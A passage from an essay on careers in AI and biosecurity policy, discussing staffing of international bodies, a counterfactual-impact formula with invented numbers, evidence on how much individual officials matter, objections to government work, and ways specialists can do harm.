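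Governments can also lend experienced staff. The IAEA uses many "cost-free experts", whose governments pay for them and who often have skills the agency could not afford from its regular budget. The UN Secretariat has been more cautious since the 1990s, when rich countries lent its peacekeeping department large numbers of officers for free. Developing countries objected that this gave the lenders too much influence, and in 1997 the General Assembly restricted such loans. The objection was fair, but the restriction made it harder for the UN to borrow a rare specialist quickly.

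The IAEA and the OPCW normally limit professional staff to about seven years. The limit brings in people with current knowledge and gives governments regular chances to place their citizens, but inspectors leave just as they have become very good at the work.

Specialists often have more direct influence in a foreign ministry or national delegation than in a secretariat, because delegates can propose text. In December 2025 Husham Ahmed of Pakistan gathered diplomats in small groups to find wording on disputed points that had slowed the biological weapons talks. Secretariat staff could have suggested the same wording privately, but a delegate could argue for it during the talks. Delegates must follow their government's instructions, though, while UN staff swear not to take instructions from any government. Delegates may also change subject at their next posting.

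Nationality affects all these routes. The UN Charter puts competence first in hiring, but also asks for staff from as many regions as possible. An excellent American or French candidate may therefore lose a post to someone from a country with few staff. Rich governments also fund some posts for their own citizens, and a candidate from a small, poor country may never hear about them. UN internships are normally unpaid, and Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, so many people could not afford to take an internship like the one in which an intern edited a draft international agreement.

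Late payment of dues reduces hiring further, because the UN responds to the resulting shortages partly by leaving posts vacant. At the end of September 2025, members' unpaid contributions to the UN's regular budget were the highest in five years, according to the United Nations (2025).

### States with few experts

Poorer countries start these negotiations with fewer specialists at home. Okolo and Raji's *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes universities without enough computers or specialised teachers, and foreign companies that hire away many of the people who qualify. It notes that rich countries drew up several influential frameworks, including the OECD's AI principles, without involving most of the countries now under pressure to follow them.

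In Geneva, a shortage of delegates can matter as much as a shortage of knowledge. At the August 2026 session, small groups on five subjects negotiated in parallel, and a delegation of two could follow at most two of them at once. The Australian delegate told the full meeting that her delegation was small and could not be in every room. About an hour before the planned close, she was seeing one compromise for the first time and asked for time to study it. Australia accepted the text before the meeting ended. Spain discovered that, while its delegate was elsewhere, another group had weakened language on gender balance.

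Australia and Spain are wealthy countries with experienced diplomats. A government whose only delegate also covers trade and human rights would probably have missed both changes. Consensus gives every state a veto, but a government can only veto changes it notices. About 70 of the convention's members did not attend the annual meeting in December 2025.

The other members also lose expertise when these countries are absent. During the August session, Uganda's delegate said that his country had many disease outbreaks and that he would be shocked if experts discussed them without people from the places affected. An outbreak specialist from Uganda may know better than a molecular biologist in Boston how an attack would first appear in a rural clinic, and which reporting duties that clinic could fulfil.

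Countries often compensate by negotiating in groups, so that a few well-briefed diplomats can represent dozens of governments. In December 2025, for example, South Africa spoke for the African members. But the group has to agree on a position first, and its experts may not know every member's circumstances.

The proposed science mechanism would help some of these countries more than others. Under the October 2025 draft, members' dues would pay for the 25 experts on the Reporting Committee to take part. The draft includes no such support for the larger Review Group, so a country entitled to send a scientist might be unable to afford the flight. At an assumed $5,000 per person, bringing one expert from each of 100 poorer members to the four-day meeting would cost $500,000 a year, almost a quarter of the convention's current budget.

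## How much one person can add, and how they can do harm

An outbreak specialist adds all her knowledge to the talks in Geneva if her country would otherwise have sent nobody, but almost nothing if it would have sent an equally good specialist. A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with them in a post and what would have happened with the likely alternative.

### A worked estimate

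In its simplest form:

counterfactual impact = chance that a relevant decision reaches the post × (chance that this person changes it − chance that the alternative hire would have changed it) × value of the change

The table applies this to three imaginary people who each spend five years in a post. The junior civil servant drafts options in a ministry and seldom sees an important decision. The committee adviser works on AI bills in a legislature. Most decisions about the treaty pass through the treaty official's office, but member states can ignore anything he suggests. All the inputs are invented. Value is measured in expected deaths avoided, so a change that lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people by 1 in 20,000 has a value of 500.

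| | Junior civil servant | Committee adviser | Treaty official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a relevant decision reaches the post | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that this person changes it | 5% | 10% | 4% |
| Chance that the alternative would have changed it | 4% | 6% | 3% |
| Value of the change | 100 | 500 | 200 |
| Impact if nobody else would have filled the post | 0.5 | 15 | 4 |
| Counterfactual impact | 0.1 | 6 | 1 |

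The subtraction makes the result sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If the alternative adviser had a 9% chance of making the change instead of 6%, the committee adviser's impact would fall from 6 to 1.5. At 11%, it would be −1.5, because the committee would have done better with the alternative adviser.

The formula also assumes that every change is an improvement. If 30% of the adviser's extra changes are harmful, and each does as much harm as each of the others does good, the average change is worth 200 and the adviser's impact falls to 2.4. If half are harmful, the impact falls to zero.

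Estimates of the value of the change vary by far the most. One sensible person might put it at 10 and another at 10,000. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts on the subject put it at 3%. These figures describe only the size of the danger, and nobody has measured how much a given law would reduce it. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should disregard such forecasts. If that is right, nobody can use the formula to work out how many lives a career will save. It can still help to compare two posts that deal with the same danger, because the disputed probability affects both equally.

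### Evidence that individuals differ

Researchers know more about whether individual officials make any difference. In *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, Kao and Ji (2025) used payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow about 2,800 aides who moved between offices in the US House of Representatives. If an aide's new office then produces more bills and the old one produces fewer, the aide was probably responsible for part of the change. They attribute at least 40% of the gap in bills between high-output and low-output offices to staff. For bills that got out of committee, where committee staff take over much of the work, the share was only 20–25%.

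An office has about 13 staff on average, so a typical aide would account for roughly 3% of the gap. The aide's measured effect includes the influence of any lobbyists who follow the aide from job to job with ideas for bills. An office that produces many bills may also produce many bad ones.

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. The officials and organisations in charge accounted for 39% of the variation in prices for near-identical goods, and individual officials for about half of that. Bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the level of a fairly good one would have saved about $10 billion a year. So even in routine work, it matters a lot who does the job. A purchasing officer can discover that they overpaid by comparing prices, but an official who writes a weak rule on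 laboratory safety may never find out that it is weak.

### Published estimates

Most published estimates come from dividing a government's budget by the number of its officials. 80,000 Hours did this for the part of the US budget that Congress sets each year and got about $700,000 per federal employee, and $142 million per Senior Executive Service member or political appointee. A similar division of staff numbers suggested that the average federal employee in Washington would spend 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service. 80,000 Hours calls the method very rough, partly because it counts the same dollar at several levels of seniority.

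80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs* puts British government spending at £157 million a year per senior civil servant, and guesses that a talented official could make that spending 1–10% more effective. That would be worth £1.6 million to £16 million a year, and the tenfold range comes entirely from the guess.

A British civil servant who contributed to *How high impact are UK policy career paths* assumed that politics determines 99% of government spending, then estimated how much of the rest each official could influence. The estimate was £340,000 a year for each of about 25,000 policy officials, but £34 million for each Treasury official who oversees spending. (The civil servant's own inputs for the Treasury, £8.5 billion and about 200 officials, give £42.5 million.) On either figure, a Treasury official could influence at least 100 times as much as the average policy official,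 so choosing the right post probably matters more than being slightly better at the job.

80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* reports several cases, from interviews, in which one aide on an appropriations committee raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior official thought that an extra $100 million for excellent government programmes was worth about as much as $50 million for similar work outside government. On these figures, a committee aide can influence more money than a foundation's grant officer, who moves up to $20 million a year. But people interviewed about their careers tend to remember their successes, and the estimate does not subtract what another aide would have done.

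These estimates are all in money, which is a poor measure of influence over catastrophic risk. For example, changing "operations per second" to "operations" in a draft law costs nothing but could determine whether the law covers anyone.

In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a student at the University of Pennsylvania estimated the value of a career in research. The student multiplied the chance of an AI catastrophe by the share of it that research might prevent, and guessed that 30% of a new researcher's contribution would not have happened if someone else had been hired. By this estimate, the career was worth as much as giving $5.1 million a year to highly effective charities. A member of the forecasting group whose estimate the student had used then pointed out that the group had put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, not 0.75%. The correction makes the career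 look better, but the student had published a result with an input that was wrong by a factor of 33, and the result had not looked absurd. A commenter also objected that the model left out the possibility that safety research does harm.

### Four objections to government careers

If a good candidate turns down a government job, someone else will usually take it. 80,000 Hours once emphasised this point, but apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for having presented it too simply. It argued that an employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, that the best candidate is often much better than the next, and that the runner-up is free to do useful work elsewhere.

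The reply is convincing for posts that few people can fill. The EU AI Office took so long to appoint its lead scientific adviser that it evidently had few suitable candidates. The reply is much less convincing for the US Tech Force, which has plenty of applicants. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* tells readers that they have a good chance of being better elected officials than whoever they would replace, though it concedes that people with other priorities may disagree. Most applicants can tell themselves something similar. They would learn more by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire them.

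The person who would otherwise have been hired may also do everything in the job description and still miss an important opportunity. In the early 1980s Tim Westmoreland, an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, was visiting scientists at the Centers for Disease Control when one told him about an outbreak of deadly pneumonia among gay men in Los Angeles. He went on to organise the first congressional hearing on AIDS, in 1982. Another competent aide might have stayed in Washington doing routine work and missed that conversation.

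The second objection is that junior staff wait years for influence. A graduate entering the British civil service needs about 15 years to reach the lowest senior grade, according to 80,000 Hours. Someone who starts in 2027 would get there around 2042, which may be soon enough to work on biological weapons but looks very late for AI. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy.

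Some junior staff do get an early chance to influence decisions. Ministers were examining only larger sums, so one British civil servant was able to settle how the Treasury allocated £250 million by persuading her seniors. Promotion is also faster in Congress, where the average House aide holds a job title for 1.3 years. However, First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that the number of core entry-level jobs there had fallen by roughly 16%, to 1,574, by 2025, and that interns now do more of the work. The objection holds for most new graduates who want to influence AI policy soon from inside an agency, but mostly not for experienced specialists, who can enter at a higher level.

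Elections also remove most political appointees and many committee staff from their jobs. The cuts of 2025 showed that American civil servants are less secure than they seemed. People who lose their posts often move to a think tank or a contractor until their party returns, which preserves their knowledge but not their access. The average House aide leaves Congress after just over two years, so Congress may lose more expertise to low pay and long hours than to elections. The objection that these jobs don't last therefore holds in Washington, where a specialist should plan on having only a few years in any post. Their work is more likely to outlast them if it ends up in a statute or a technical standard than in an executive order.

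An expert who works in government or an international agency might do more good in research, advocacy or a company. Researchers suggested a computation threshold for AI models before President Biden's executive order on AI set one. ControlAI, an advocacy group, won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians with about three staff. An engineer at an AI company can fix a dangerous model before any official hears of it. Defenders of government work reply that a proposal achieves nothing until an official turns it into a workable rule, and that only a state can force a company to comply.

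That shows that governments need some specialists, but not that the next specialist should join a government. This objection is the hardest to answer in general because the answer depends on what is scarcest at the time. In late 2026, Congress has three serious AI bills or drafts and few aides who can check them, so taking a committee post looks more useful than writing a fourth proposal. A few years earlier, when legislators had few proposals to work from, research may well have been the better choice.

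### Ways of doing harm

Most of the federal employees who spoke to 80,000 Hours could name a large benefit from their work, though 80,000 Hours could not check their stories. They said the benefit came more often from stopping a harmful policy than from starting a good one. The people behind those harmful policies had usually meant well too. It is not much of an excuse that somebody else would have done the damage, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a person can still have done a lot of harm even if their true effect is half of what it appears to be.

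A specialist who presents AI safety as one party's cause may gain quick support and lose it at the next election. President Biden's plan to make companies report large training runs ended after the White House changed parties. It would be hard to blame staff for that, and they may even make such reversals less likely. Kao and Ji found that aides moderated the bills of the more extreme members within each party. On less partisan questions, staff accounted for 80% of the ideological differences between offices. How to define a frontier model is probably still a less partisan question, and a specialist can keep it so for longer by helping members of both parties with it.

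Officials can also make people feel safer than they are. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the air in Lower Manhattan was safe to breathe. The agency's inspector general found in 2003 that it had lacked sufficient data to say so, and that White House officials had pressed it to add reassurance and remove warnings. NIST unintentionally did something similar when it kept Dual EC in an official standard. An AI testing institute runs the same risk whenever it finds nothing alarming in a short test. UK AISI partly addresses this by publishing what its tests left out, though that helps only people who read beyond the headline.

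Some mistakes are hard to undo. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, in any amount. As chemists learned to detect much smaller traces, the rule came to cover pesticide residues that posed a negligible risk. Congress did not exempt them until 1996. A fixed computation threshold would instead cover too little over time. Drafters can reduce this problem by setting a date for the rule to expire or for an agency to review it, but an expiry date also gives opponents a chance to end a good rule.

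Warning people about a danger can also teach someone how to cause it. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague about biological and chemical weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". In the message, which appears in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, he attributed this to repeated public statements about how easily such weapons could be made. An adviser who describes an attack vividly to get a minister's attention should therefore think about who else will read the memo.

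Governments have published hazardous details themselves. In March 2006 the US government put a large archive of captured Iraqi documents online. Congressional Republicans had pressed for this in the hope of finding evidence of the danger Iraq posed before the war, according to Physics Today's *US posts nuclear primer on the web* (2006). In November the government shut the site down after complaints, including one from the International Atomic Energy Agency, that some of the documents amounted to a manual for building an atomic bomb. *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* (Cornwell, 2006) reported that the government then began reviewing the site's content. The newsletter Secrecy News (2006) argued that the press had been too credulous, since people had been saying the same about other published documents for decades. Even if the danger was small, a nuclear specialist with the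 authority to withhold documents could have removed it before publication.

The last kind of harm happens gradually, as specialists keep quiet to protect their influence. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966, later described how officials with doubts about the Vietnam War did this. Each kept quiet to remain influential for the next decision, then did the same when that decision came. He called this the "effectiveness trap". A specialist on AI or pandemics can easily fall into it, because most colleagues have other priorities and each compromise looks reasonable on its own. It may help to write down, before taking the job, which decisions would be worth a quarrel or a resignation. Friends outside government can also point out when the specialist starts defending things they used to oppose, although friends who all share the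 same views will miss the same mistakes.

### Who fits where

Technical depth matters most in testing institutes and specialised agencies, where staff have to find flaws in experiments. Congress and the White House suit people who like fast, sociable and political work and can cover several subjects at once. The British civil service also prefers all-rounders, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a strong researcher with poor social skills would do better at a university or think tank. Kao and Ji's results suggest that good congressional aides add most when they work for an effective member, and that aides in the same office can largely substitute for one another.

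Citizenship determines whether many people can work in government. Most US federal jobs require US citizenship, though some congressional offices can employ permanent residents. Dual nationality or many close friends abroad can make a security clearance harder to get. Britain opens many civil service posts to Commonwealth citizens, and UK AISI has even looser nationality rules for technical jobs.

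Jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, and few people switch sides. Even past donations to one party can rule someone out of posts under the other. A person who wants to advise both parties is better off in the career civil service, GAO or the Congressional Research Service, but has to accept that politicians will set the direction.

People who could work in more than one country also have to choose between a powerful government and one where they would have more influence over decisions. Suppose a decision in Washington matters 50 times as much as a similar one in a small country. The small country is then the better choice only if the person is more than 50 times as likely to change the decision there, say 11% against 0.2%. That is possible in a ministry with only one official working on AI, but a small state can do little to an American company that ignores it.

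American states act faster than the federal government, and fewer specialists compete for their jobs. California has many of the leading AI companies, although Congress could override its laws. Large governments also contain small teams. When 80,000 Hours counted, the British team preparing for health emergencies had about 65 people, and the office advising ministers on science had about 80.

Staff at an international secretariat may not be able to choose the work where they would make the most difference. *Individuals in Institutions* (Clark, Dolan and Hanson, 2025) studies the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and its formal model predicts that managers assign their best staff to the most important member states. A specialist who mainly wants to help a poorer country might do more by working for its government. In treaty talks that require consensus, that government has the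 same formal veto as the United States, and it may have nobody else who understands the text.
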